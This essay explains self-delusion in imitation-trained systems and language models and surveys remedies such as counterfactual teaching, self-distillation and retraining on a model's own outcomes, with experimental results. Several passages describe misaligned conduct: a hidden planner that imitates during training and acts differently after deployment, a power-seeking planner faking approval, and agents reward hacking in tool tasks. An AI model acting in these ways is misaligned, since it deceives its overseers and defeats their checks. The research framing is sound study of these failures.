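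Suppose drivers making a delivery can cross a frozen lake or go round it. The ice is thick on half of all days, but nobody can tell which days. Drivers who cross on thick ice arrive early, those who cross on thin ice fall in, and those who go round always arrive late. Every recording marked "early" therefore shows a driver crossing on thick ice. An imitator prompted with "early" predicts with certainty that the ice will hold, so it crosses the lake every time and falls in on half of its trips. Recorded drivers who chose their route at random fell in on only a quarter of their trips.

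Neither the imitator nor its operators intended for anyone to drown. The marker excludes everyone who took the same risk and failed. This imitator already departs somewhat from pure imitation, since it copies only successful attempts. But the example shows how asking for better results can turn an ordinary gap in knowledge into recklessness.

### How a misinformed system differs from one that seeks power

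The deletion example and a deliberate attack on the database would look similar in the company's logs, but they call for different responses. If engineers connect the imitator to the manager's phone records, it stops making unapproved deletions, because it no longer has to infer approval from its own actions. A planner whose goal was to delete the database would have no reason to stop, and might look for a way to fake an approval.

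Another difference is that more accurate beliefs make a power-seeking planner more dangerous but a misinformed imitator safer. Engineers who correct a system's delusion therefore need to know whether the system also has a harmful goal, because the delusion may be the only thing keeping its plans from working.

Misinformed systems aren't always easy to correct, though. The deluded bandit player became more confident in an arm after it failed to pay, and the medical imitator explains away a rash. Weak or ambiguous evidence may not change their behaviour, and an operator could mistake this for deliberate resistance. But a deluded imitator may wrongly believe that it has permission to continue or, just as easily, that someone has told it to stop, whereas a power-seeking planner would have reason to protect itself from shutdown whatever its goal was.

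### Weak imitators and the temptation to add a reward

The delusion could also create danger indirectly, if developers respond to it by training the system to pursue a reward. A clinic whose imitator harms 9% of patients will not keep using it as it is. Suppose the clinic trains it further, with a reward for every patient who has no allergic reaction. The system can maximize this reward by giving everyone the other antibiotic, although the doctor thought penicillin was the better drug for 90% of them. It would then cause no reactions, but it would also lose the resemblance to the doctor that made it seem safe. A better reward would also count recovery, but the clinic would then be relying on its ability to specify a good reward, which it had hoped to avoid.

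Douglas and colleagues cite earlier work on the incentives to build goal-directed systems, which are useful for many things, and on the difficulty of specifying desirable goals for them. Whether reward training makes current systems dangerous in practice is a separate, empirical question.

Self-delusion is probably a minor part of the pressure to use reinforcement learning. Reflection, for example, used it mainly to improve its model's reasoning, and developers would want that improvement even if their imitators had no delusions. Some delusions also have simpler remedies, since the clinic could give the imitator the allergy notes. Delusion gives developers a reason to use reinforcement learning mainly where nobody can supply the missing information, as with most of the text that language models learn from.

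## Can self-delusion be cured without giving the system a goal?

Recordings show what an expert does after the expert's own actions, but an imitator working alone has to continue from actions it chose itself. Engineers can fix this by letting the imitator act during training and asking the expert what to do next. The imitator still learns only to match the expert, so it has no reward to pursue. This method cures the delusion, but it requires an expert who has the hidden information and can answer at every step.

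### Let the learner act, then ask the expert

Ortega and colleagues call this method *counterfactual teaching*. Each training run begins with a hidden fact θ, such as the location of the prize, which the expert knows and the learner doesn't. Every step then goes as follows:

1. The learner gives a probability to each action the expert might take.
2. It draws its own action from those probabilities and carries it out.
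3. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point.
4. Training penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action.
5. The run continues from the learner's action, and the expert's answer has no further effect on it.

The expert's action is counterfactual because nobody carries it out. Training penalizes the learner only for giving too little probability to what the expert would have done, not for what the learner did.

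Suppose the player in the box game may open a second box. The learner opens box 1, finds the frog, and the expert says to open box 2. The recordings contained no frogs, but about half of these training runs contain one, so the learner gets plenty of examples of what to do after finding it.

Training traces each penalty back through the network's calculations and adjusts the numbers that contributed to it. Ortega and colleagues stop this trace at the sampled action, so that the action counts as an intervention. Stopping it there also matters for safety, because if a penalty at step 10 could influence the choice at step 3, training could lower the penalty by steering the learner towards situations in which the expert is easy to predict. The learner would then be choosing actions for their effects, which imitation was supposed to avoid.

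### Why the delusion disappears

Counting cases in the five-armed bandit shows how the method works. The example uses 2,000 games in which the expert pulled arm 3 first and 2,000 in which an untrained learner, choosing at random, pulled it first.

| | Expert pulled arm 3 | Learner pulled arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which arm 3 is best | 1,200 | 400 |
| Arm 3 is best but paid nothing | 300 | 100 |
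| Another arm is best and arm 3 paid nothing | 600 | 1,200 |
| Share of failures in which arm 3 is best | 1/3 | 1/13 |
| Chance that the expert would pull arm 3 next | 27% | 14% |

A cloned imitator trains on the first column and learns to pull arm 3 again 27% of the time after a failure. Counterfactual teaching uses the second column, so the learner pulls it again 14% of the time, which is correct for an action it chose itself. The learner doesn't need to be told to treat its actions as interventions, because they already are interventions during training.

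The general proof follows the same reasoning. The probability that a training run has hidden fact θ and a particular history is

P(θ) × (learner's probabilities for its actions) × (environment's probabilities for its responses, given θ).

The learner can't see θ, so the middle factor is the same for every θ and cancels. Among runs with that history, each θ therefore appears in proportion to P(θ) times the probability of the responses, which is the intervening formula. The logarithmic penalty is lowest when the learner's probabilities equal the average of the expert's answers over those runs. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently flexible learner ends up with P(next action | do(past actions), past observations). Its parameters can then stay fixed, and it can work without the expert.

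### DAgger asks the same question for another reason

An older algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), follows nearly the same steps. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the engineers add these answers to the training data and repeat the cycle. A closely related algorithm, FORWARD, also queries an expert. Swamy and colleagues point out that counterfactual teaching is mathematically equivalent to FORWARD with the logarithmic penalty.

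DAgger is meant to correct compounding error by showing a learner that has drifted out of its lane how a person would steer back. According to Ortega and colleagues, this helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, since a learner that predicted the expert perfectly would rarely leave the lane. Self-delusion affects even a perfect predictor, so the learner still needs the expert's answers when some information is hidden from it.

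Engineers who used DAgger only to stop a robot from drifting may therefore have cured its self-delusion too, if their expert had information the robot lacked and the robot's record included its past actions.

### What the cure costs

The expert has to be available during training and know θ. This is easy when the expert is a program that can read the position of every object in a simulator. A human expert has to watch the learner and keep saying what to do, often in situations they would never have gotten into themselves.

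The learner also has to make mistakes before it can be corrected. In the penicillin example, the doctor could teach it to switch drugs in 53% of cases when a patient who has taken penicillin develops a rash. But the learner would first have to give penicillin to allergic patients, so a clinic would want to train it in a simulation, and would then have to trust that the simulation is accurate.

Language adds another difficulty. Ortega and colleagues note that a model should draw different inferences from a word it wrote than from the same word written by a user, so it should treat them almost as two different symbols. Three past symbols that can each be 0 or 1 have eight possible histories. Distinguishing whether the model or the user wrote each symbol raises that to 64. Nobody knows in advance who will write which part of a conversation, so the model has to learn about every symbol both as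 its own and as the user's.

Counterfactual teaching also doesn't give the learner the information it lacks. The medical imitator still can't see the notes, so it still gives penicillin to some allergic patients. In Poisoned Doors, the expert would never tell the learner to try the code, so the learner still wouldn't find it.

The cure mostly helps the safety argument. The learner still can't give any action more probability than the expert would under the most favourable θ. Training also now covers many of the strange situations the learner creates, where recordings were no guide.

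Counterfactual teaching does weaken one part of the argument. Cohen and Hutter doubted that a hidden planner inside an imitator would come to believe its outputs affect the world, since it never observes them doing so. A learner under counterfactual teaching observes the effects of its outputs at every step. Ortega and colleagues even train it to predict the environment's responses, although they suggest that training on the expert's actions alone might be enough. Counterfactual teaching therefore supplies some of the knowledge a planner would need, though it doesn't give the learner a goal.

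### When asking the expert is enough to catch up

Even a learner with correct beliefs starts out knowing less than the expert, so it makes early mistakes. Swamy and colleagues worked out when these mistakes stop mattering. They compared *on-policy* methods, which train on situations the learner produced, with *off-policy* methods such as behavioural cloning, which train only on situations the expert produced.

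Their measure is the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's, over an ever longer run. Let H be the most that the expert would ever lose in recovering from a single mistake. For on-policy methods that query the expert, they prove that

long-run shortfall ≤ H × (matching error that remains in the long run).

If H is 5 points and the remaining error is 1%, the learner falls short by at most 0.05 points per step. If the learner's history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the remaining error goes to zero, the shortfall also goes to zero. The reward is used only for this comparison, not for training.

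For cloning, the limit is the sum of the errors at every step, so early errors always count. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems the shortfall is about that large, even though the clone's error on the expert's histories shrinks to zero. This can happen in the bandit, where a few of the expert's pulls reveal the best arm, so the clone soon predicts the expert's next pull as well as possible. When the clone plays alone, it sees its own pulls, which reveal nothing about the best arm. An engineer who tested the clone only on fresh recordings of the expert would see it improve with every round and have no warning that it fails when it plays alone.

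In their bandit simulations, Swamy and colleagues computed the learners' beliefs directly from the formulas. The intervening learner's success therefore shows what correct beliefs achieve, but it doesn't show whether training a network would produce them.

Their robot experiments tested that by comparing DAgger with cloning on the running robot with the hidden target speed and on a four-legged robot that was given its target speed only at step 200. Each method was trained four times with only the present moment as input and four times with the last five steps. The longer history made cloning worse but caused no sharp decline for DAgger, which also predicted the expert's actions far better in the situations its own actions led to. When the target appeared at step 200, every method's error fell, and DAgger's fell the most. Two tasks are a small sample, and five steps are a short memory for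 working out a hidden fact, but the results point in the direction the theory predicts.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for methods that never query the expert. The learner practises in the environment while a second program measures how the learner's behaviour differs from the expert's, and training reduces those differences. This is useful when only recordings of the expert are available. However, the second program's output works as a score, so the learner is still optimising something, even if it is only resemblance to a person.

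### Teachers that have seen the answer

Developers of language models have recently adopted a method with almost the same structure, mainly to make reasoning training more efficient. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model computes probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher's input also contains a written solution to the problem.

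This amounts to counterfactual teaching with a machine as the expert. The student acts without the hidden information, and an informed teacher then shows what it would have done at each point the student reached. The student wrote its text without seeing the solution, so the text isn't evidence about which solution the teacher has. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the student does best by matching the teacher's average over the possible solutions, which always leaves some error. If two solutions are equally likely and the teacher would be certain of a different next token under each, the student should give each token 50%, and its penalty stays at about 0.69.

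They also measured how much the hidden solution helps. They took failed attempts at mathematics problems, cut them off partway, and let the model continue with or without the solution. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the figures were 67% and 50%. The solution made little difference on attempts that had originally succeeded.

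So the teacher is a fallible expert, since it often fails to rescue an attempt even when given the solution. Self-distillation also helped larger students less. It raised average scores on three sets of competition problems by 3.05 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 1.98 for the 4-billion and only 0.14 for the 8-billion.

Hossain and colleagues got better results by training mostly on attempts that ended in a correct answer, with gains of 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes. This makes sense for raising mathematics scores, but it would be a poor cure for self-delusion because it discards the runs in which the learner guessed wrong and most needs to find that out. In the box game, it would discard every run with a frog.

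Longer training can do harm. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. Meanwhile, the student increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it had never seen. In one answer, it rechecked its work after finding that its calculation disagreed with the supposed reference solution.

This looks much like the problem the method should cure, since the student acts as if it had observed something it never did. Yang and colleagues attribute it to training on one example at a time. Each example pushes the student towards one particular solution, and although these pushes cancel on average, their effects on a network need not. The phrase itself may have a simpler cause, which is that a teacher with a reference solution will sometimes mention it, whichever solution it is, so even a student that matched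 the teacher's average perfectly would sometimes mention one too. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a teacher that uses its extra knowledge without mentioning it.

Other work finds a similar pattern. *DOPD* (2026) found that giving extra information to only one of the two models produced small early gains, then worse performance and less varied answers from the student. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length before answering. The students had learned to skip a stage of reasoning they still needed. The teacher could skip it because it had the solution, just as the doctor with the notes didn't need to ask about allergies.

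These results are only weak evidence against counterfactual teaching in general. A student gets no new information from outside while it works on a mathematics problem, so it has no outside evidence of which solution the teacher has. The solution also isn't strictly hidden, because a good enough student could derive it from the question. This may be why the teacher's advantage shrinks in larger models. And the experiments measured accuracy, not whether the students had stopped treating their own guesses as evidence.

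Tasks with tools are closer to what the theory describes, because the tools and customers respond to the agent's actions. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained agents to plan trips and serve shoppers, using a teacher that saw a record of how a stronger model had completed the task. Their on-policy method did well, sometimes better than the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. But it also rewarded the agent for success, so the gains don't show what imitation alone would achieve. They had to remove a tool for transferring customers to a human because it consistently led to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

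Nobody can apply the method in full to pre-training, because the people who wrote the training text would have to continue the model's drafts. Even if they could, the method wouldn't teach a model that guesses "Maxwell" wrote a paper to admit that it doesn't know. If the guess is right 20% of the time, a writer who knows the answer would correct it the other 80%, and the model would learn to retract the name about that often. But the writer would then give the true name, so the model would learn to replace one confident guess with another. To teach it to say "I don't know who wrote this", the developers would need a teacher who sometimes doesn't know the answer.

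### A coin decides who acts

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, takes a different approach that never requires the demonstrator to comment on the learner's actions. A coin flip decides at each point whether the learner watches the demonstrator act or has to act itself.

The learner considers every program in a very broad class that can generate a complete interaction, both the actions and the world's responses. The world is everything outside the learner, including the demonstrator. Shorter programs start with more weight. For example, a 100-bit program can start with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The learner then acts and updates its weights as in Thompson sampling, without counting its own actions as evidence.

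This update rule prevents self-delusion but can leave the learner unable to choose between programs that differ only in how they act for it. One program might always prescribe as the doctor does, while another predicts the doctor equally well but prescribes nothing whenever the learner has to act. Both fit all the data the world will ever produce, and the learner's own actions don't count as evidence for either. The hidden planner that imitates people throughout training and changes its behaviour after deployment exploits the same ambiguity.

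Ortega's solution is to flip a coin whenever an action is due. The result determines whether the demonstrator or the learner supplies the action, and the learner must form its prediction without knowing it. A program therefore cannot predict one action for the demonstrator's turns and take a different one on the learner's. This lets the learner use what it sees on the demonstrator's turns to work out how to act on its own turns.

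### At most 69 mistakes, or 624

The theorem compares each of the learner's actions with the one the world would have supplied at that point. Suppose that this target action is always fully determined by what has happened so far. Then

expected number of mismatches over an endless run ≤ r × C,

where C is the negative natural logarithm of the true program's starting weight, and r is the highest odds that the learner, rather than the world, has to act. For a 100-bit program, C is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3.

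| Share of actions the learner supplies | r | Expected mismatches, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 69 |
| 90% | 9 | 624 |
| 99% | 99 | 6,862 |

The proof has two parts. First, the weighted collection of programs gives the world's output at least w times the probability that the true program gives it, where w is the true program's starting weight. Over the whole run, the learner's total logarithmic penalty can therefore exceed the true program's by at most −ln w, which is C. The demonstrator's actions are part of that output, so C also bounds the total error in predicting them. Second, the coin flip doesn't depend on what the next action would be. The learner's turns are therefore a fair sample of all turns, and its expected errors there are at most r times those in the demonstrator's turns.

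If the demonstrator acts partly at random, a single mismatch is weak evidence of an error, so the theorem limits how often the learner's probabilities are far off. With a fair coin and a 100-bit program, the learner's probabilities are expected to differ from the target by more than ten percentage points on at most about 3,466 turns.

A finite total of mismatches over an endless run is a strong result, but a 100-bit program is less than 13 bytes long. If describing the world and the people in it took a one-megabyte program, the limit with a fair coin would be about 5.5 million mismatches. The full method also considers too many programs for any computer to run it.

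To keep r at 9, the demonstrator has to supply at least one action in ten forever. By contrast, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator asks for help less and less often. An ordinary chatbot writes all of its own replies once it is in use, so its odds have no upper limit and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Where the guarantee stops

Ortega gives two ways the coin can fail. One is selection bias, where the choice of who acts depends on what the right action would be. If the doctor glanced at each patient's notes and took over all the allergic ones, the learner would see almost only prescriptions of the other antibiotic, and would then prescribe it to patients who should have had penicillin. The coin also fails when the learner can tell in advance which turns are its own. Even a slight difference in how the software presents the two kinds of turn might be enough.

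He also states that the results are "not safety guarantees". They limit how far the learner departs from what the world would have done, but not the consequences of those departures, and any of the 69 mistakes could be fatal. The method also does not rule out goals. The learner can pick up any behaviour that a program could produce, including the pursuit of reward, so it will have goals if whatever it imitates has them.

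Another condition of the theorem bears on hidden information. The world must be "primitive", meaning that it isn't a mixture of possible worlds, one of which chance selected before the interaction began. Self-delusion arises in exactly such mixtures. The bandit, for example, is a mixture of five worlds, one for each arm that might be best. So the theorem might seem to work only where there was no delusion to cure.

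A lasting hidden fact is no obstacle if it stays the same and has a short description. If arm 3 is best for the whole run, a single program with "arm 3 is best" written into it can describe the world. This program is primitive, and the theorem applies. Specifying one of five arms takes about 2.3 extra bits, so for an expert who always pulls the best arm, the hidden fact adds only about 1.6 to the expected number of mismatches the theorem allows with a fair coin.

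The condition fails when hidden facts keep changing. Each new patient comes with new notes, which affect both the doctor's prescription and the patient's later reaction. In a primitive world, the next event depends only on the existing record and fresh randomness, so the same prescription must have the same consequences whoever wrote it. Here the consequences differ depending on who wrote it, which is also why the fairness assumption of Cohen and colleagues fails.

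Writing every patient's allergies into the program would make the world primitive again, but the program would grow by about 0.47 bits per patient. The limit on mismatches would then grow without bound as the number of patients increased. Ortega doesn't work through such a case, but this follows from his definitions. The learner's beliefs about each patient could still be correct, because it would treat a doctor's prescriptions, but not its own, as evidence about the allergy. It would keep making mistakes only because it couldn't read the notes.

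## Do language models delude themselves, and does reinforcement learning stop it?

Language models often perform worse when their context includes their own earlier output. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure this effect in large models, but most don't distinguish self-delusion from other possible causes. The evidence that further training stops self-delusion comes mainly from small models playing simple games.

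### What a direct test would look like

Suppose a language model guesses the author of a research paper correctly 20% of the time, while people who name an author in writing are right 95% of the time. A tester could have the model write a name and then estimate the probability that the name is right. A model without the delusion would assign about 20% to its own guess and about 95% to the same name written by an informed person, while a deluded model would assign 95% to both.

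Chat software marks which words came from the user and which from the model, so a model could learn to make this distinction. Ortega and colleagues work out what it should do in a short exchange in which a person supplies the first and third words, x₁ and x₃, and the model supplies the second, x₂. If θ is what the person knows, the correct belief is

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

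The model's own word isn't evidence about θ, but it still helps in interpreting the person's reply. "No, it's tacos" makes sense as a correction only because the model has just said cheeseburgers.

The marks alone don't prevent the delusion. In supervised fine-tuning, the assistant's turns may be written by a human trainer who looked up the answer, so the model can learn to treat whatever appears there as well informed. Examples that contain facts unavailable to the model could make this worse, because they train it to state such facts with the trainer's confidence.

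Most experiments on large models have measured something easier, which is whether a model does worse when its earlier words remain in its input.

### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total.

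All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below an even chance within 15 turns, so its accuracy per turn must have dropped.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They checked only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so errors already in the total didn't count against it. Accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, because the input was long. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble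 with the long input, but wrong earlier answers still made them less accurate.

This isn't a clear case of self-delusion, because the model's input includes the dictionary and every word it needs. The input leaves out only what kind of writer produced the answers. In ordinary text, someone who has made many mistakes will probably make more, so a good predictor should predict more wrong sums after a page of them. Sinha and colleagues describe a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". If that is right, the model treats its past answers as evidence that the demonstrator is careless, which has the same structure as self-delusion. But it may just be continuing a pattern, as it does when a user gives it worked examples to follow. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

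Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three tests of language-model agents. They estimated that about 20% of the failures resembled self-conditioning in GAIA, which sets questions for a general assistant, 33% in WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% in ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These percentages are rough because they depend on a subjective reading of what went wrong. Some of these agents had misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output, which is closer to self-delusion. For example, an agent may write that it has searched a cupboard and later rely on this even if it never looked.

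### When a request arrives in pieces

What a user wants is also hidden information until the user explains it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came over several turns than when the model received it whole. Models that received all the pieces in one list kept about 95% of their scores on the whole instructions, so the splitting itself did little harm.

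In one of the problems, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model given only this information might answer three hours. If the user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the correct answer becomes five hours, because the boy gains only 12 an hour. Laban and colleagues found that models often made assumptions about missing details, offered a complete answer too early and then relied on it too much.

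They ran each conversation ten times to see how much the results varied. Models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Self-delusion could produce this pattern, since the deluded bandit players also committed to early guesses that were sometimes right.

Another possible explanation is that models misunderstand what users mean. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to this misunderstanding rather than to a lack of ability. A model could misread a vague request at every turn without using its own answers as evidence.

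Laban and colleagues also tried a version in which the user repeated the whole request at the end. The model then had every detail of the request, so if it had been deluded only about those details, it should have recovered completely. The scores below are averages over four of the tasks for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| How GPT-4o received the request | Score |
|---|---|
| All the pieces in one list | 90.9 |
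| In pieces, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 |
| In pieces | 59.1 |

Repeating the request recovered just over half of the loss, but the earlier conversation still lowered the model's score by about 14 points. This could be self-delusion, if the model kept treating its own assumptions as additional wishes of the user, which the final list neither mentioned nor ruled out. Laban and colleagues similarly suggest that long replies can confuse a model about which requirements came from the user and which from itself. But the model might also have been patching up an old answer when it should have started again.

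### Taking the model's own words away

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of a model's own words more directly. In finished conversations of the kind Laban and colleagues had designed, they replaced every model reply before the last one with "Acknowledged" and left the user's messages unchanged. They then had the model write its final answer again.

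Removing the models' own words from 2,973 conversations raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The conversations were with five models, including two from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Receiving the request in pieces had lowered these models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so removing their own words recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

Although the average change was small, there were large changes in both directions. In pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Scores rose by 0.22 in tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.13 in programming. Shorter inputs don't explain the improvement, because in a smaller set of 264 conversations the gain was practically the same when Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until it matched the length of the original reply.

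Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement led to a better result. Chance probably accounts for some of this, because when they ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

These results show that a model's earlier replies cause some of its later failures, but not that self-delusion is the reason, because those replies contain useful work as well as guesses. A programmer, for example, needs the draft the user is commenting on. A model without the delusion would keep the draft but wouldn't treat it as evidence of what the user wants.

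Huang, Choshen and colleagues found a similar effect in real conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often led to better answers than keeping the full replies, according to another language model acting as judge. In one conversation, a user asked for code based on UMAP, a technique for simplifying complex data, and later asked for another technique, t-SNE, instead. The model copied a setting that suited only UMAP from the earlier code into the new code, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when the earlier reply was hidden.

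The model seems to have treated a choice from the assistant's earlier reply as part of the user's request. However, in their main comparison, Huang and colleagues used assistant replies from the recorded conversations, not replies by the models they were testing. Their result therefore concerns how models treat text in the assistant's turns, whoever wrote it.

Even one sentence can strongly affect what a model does. In a test reported in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model while it was choosing a move on a grid. They added a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that it had looked at the grid again and that its second choice was correct. In the 201 cases of the main analysis, the model always switched to that move if its confidence in its first choice had been below 70%, and it still switched 62.5% of the time when its confidence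 had been at least 95%.

Here the model acted on a report of an observation that nobody had made. But relying on one's own notes is usually sensible. People who add up a long column of numbers trust the subtotal they wrote down, because they calculated it. A language model's notes can also record real calculations, but a guess about a hidden fact looks the same in the notes as a calculated result.

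### How retraining corrects the trader's belief

The stock trader example from Douglas and colleagues shows how further training on a model's own actions can remove the delusion. Let o be the direction of the price, which only the expert knows. The chance of a profit after buying that the model learns from the recordings is

Σ P(profit | buy, o) × P(o | expert buys) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1,

where the sum runs over the two directions, rise and fall, and the expert buys only before a rise. When the model buys, its choice has nothing to do with the price, and the true chance is

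Σ P(profit | buy, o) × P(o) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The remedy is to let the model trade, record the results and train it further on those records. Half of the recorded purchases lose money, so the model learns to put the chance of a profit at one half. This method is much easier to apply than counterfactual teaching because nobody needs to know the hidden fact.

The method needs real outcomes, and chance must determine the hidden fact independently of what the model does. If developers tested the model only on days when the expert had bought, every purchase it made would succeed, and the extra training would strengthen the false belief.

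### Correct beliefs, but still no information

After retraining, the trader still can't predict which way the price will go, so it still loses half the time, but it now has a reason to find out. Suppose a profit is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a report that reveals the direction of the price costs 0.1. A deluded trader expects to earn 1 without the report and 0.9 with it, so it has no reason to buy one. With correct beliefs, it expects to earn 0 without the report, so the report is worth buying.

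A pure imitator of the expert would never buy the report, because the expert never needed one. RL can teach the model to buy it if the model sometimes does so already. A language model probably would, since its training text describes many people looking things up. If it bought the report in one of every 1,000 attempts, 100,000 attempts would include about 100 examples of how much better this works.

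RL fine-tuning corrects beliefs less directly than the method in the trader example, which trains the model to predict what follows its actions. RL makes rewarded actions more likely, and doesn't have to train the model to predict anything. If there is no report to buy, buying shares at random earns the same reward on average as selling them at random. RL then doesn't correct the model's belief, and when asked, the model may still say that its next trade will make a profit. RL corrects the delusion only where it leads to worse actions, such as continuing penicillin after an allergic patient has developed a rash.

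### What changed in the padlock game

Douglas and colleagues define the amount of delusion as a *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

λ = Σ p(a | s) × ln [p(a | s) / p(a)],

where the sum runs over all actions. Here p(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a when the hidden state is s, and p(a) is the probability that the model gives the same action without knowing s. If the price is about to rise, the expert certainly buys and the model buys half the time, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the hidden state makes no difference to the expert's actions, λ is zero.

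This definition measures how much the missing information matters to the expert's choice, and therefore how much room there is for delusion. It doesn't quite capture the false belief itself. After retraining, the trader correctly predicts that half its trades will fail, but it still buys half the time, so λ is still 0.69. Douglas and colleagues used a better measure in their experiment, comparing the model's predictions of success with the true chances.

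The experiment used the padlock game, in which experts always know the full code but the model can learn only the first ten of the 15 switches. The researchers let the trained model play, marked games as failures if the lock stayed shut, and trained the model further on these records.

| Training | Measured delusion (nats) | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
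| Random games only | Not reported | 0.05% |

Training the model on its own games removed most of its delusion but hardly improved its play. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches once tries six of the 32 possible combinations, counting the starting one, and would open the lock in about 19% of games. Both models trained on expert games did almost that well. Their scores are consistent with never flipping a switch back to try another combination.

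Douglas and colleagues say that the retrained model is generally more likely to open the lock, because it has seen attempts fail and can choose strategies that try more combinations. The improvement was less than one percentage point, which is weak evidence for this. The experiment better supports their other claim, that developers can teach most of a task from expert recordings and then remove the delusion with little further training, because the model that learned from random games alone almost never opened the lock.

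### A player who can't count on its own next move

Retraining also corrects predictor-policy incoherence. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this incoherence with a card game in which nothing is hidden. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the other two cards are. Any other sequence loses.

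Suppose the recordings show people choosing at random. They win with three diamonds in 1/8 of games, and win after starting with a heart in 1/4 of games. So 1/3 of the winners started with a diamond, and a model that has to act like a winner will start with a diamond only 1/3 of the time.

But a diamond would be the better choice for this model. Every winner who started with a diamond went on to play two more, so the model would do that too and would always win. It usually plays a heart because most people in the recordings who started with a diamond didn't go on to play two more.

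Suppose the model now plays, and we retrain it on the games it wins. It starts with a diamond in 1/3 of games and wins all of them. It starts with a heart in the other 2/3 and wins half of those, which is also 1/3 of all games. Half of the winning games therefore start with a diamond, so the retrained model starts with a diamond half the time. Each further round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, because a diamond start wins twice as often as a heart start.

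| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| People in the recordings | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model acting like a winner | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| Retrained four times | 8/9 | 17/18 |

The deluded trader is wrong about a fact that was settled before it acted, while this card player in effect relies on a wrong prediction of its own later choices. More information wouldn't help the card player, because it can already see everything in the game.

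### What the proof assumes

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on successful games leads to an optimal policy. For a single choice, the probability of action a after k rounds is proportional to

(original probability of a) × (chance of success after a)ᵏ.

If an action succeeds 90% as often as the best one, its odds relative to the best fall to about 12% of their original value after 20 rounds. In longer games, later choices improve regardless of the first choice, and the first choice then adjusts to the better play that follows it.

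The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and an outcome of either success or failure. The original players must give every action some probability, because retraining can't increase a probability of zero. The model must also learn perfectly from its successful games in every round. An optimal policy here is one with the highest possible chance of success, so the retraining that removes the incoherence also makes the model optimise for success instead of imitating the players.

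The theorem assumes that the player can see the whole situation, so it doesn't apply to the trader. Douglas and colleagues give a separate argument for hidden information. They say that it extends to longer games, but acknowledge that their formal treatment covers only a single observation and a single action.

They also tested retraining in noughts and crosses, using a *Decision Transformer*, a sequence model that takes the desired result as part of its input. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games and asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. With a draw counting as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it moved first, and 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. Its score when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all of those games.

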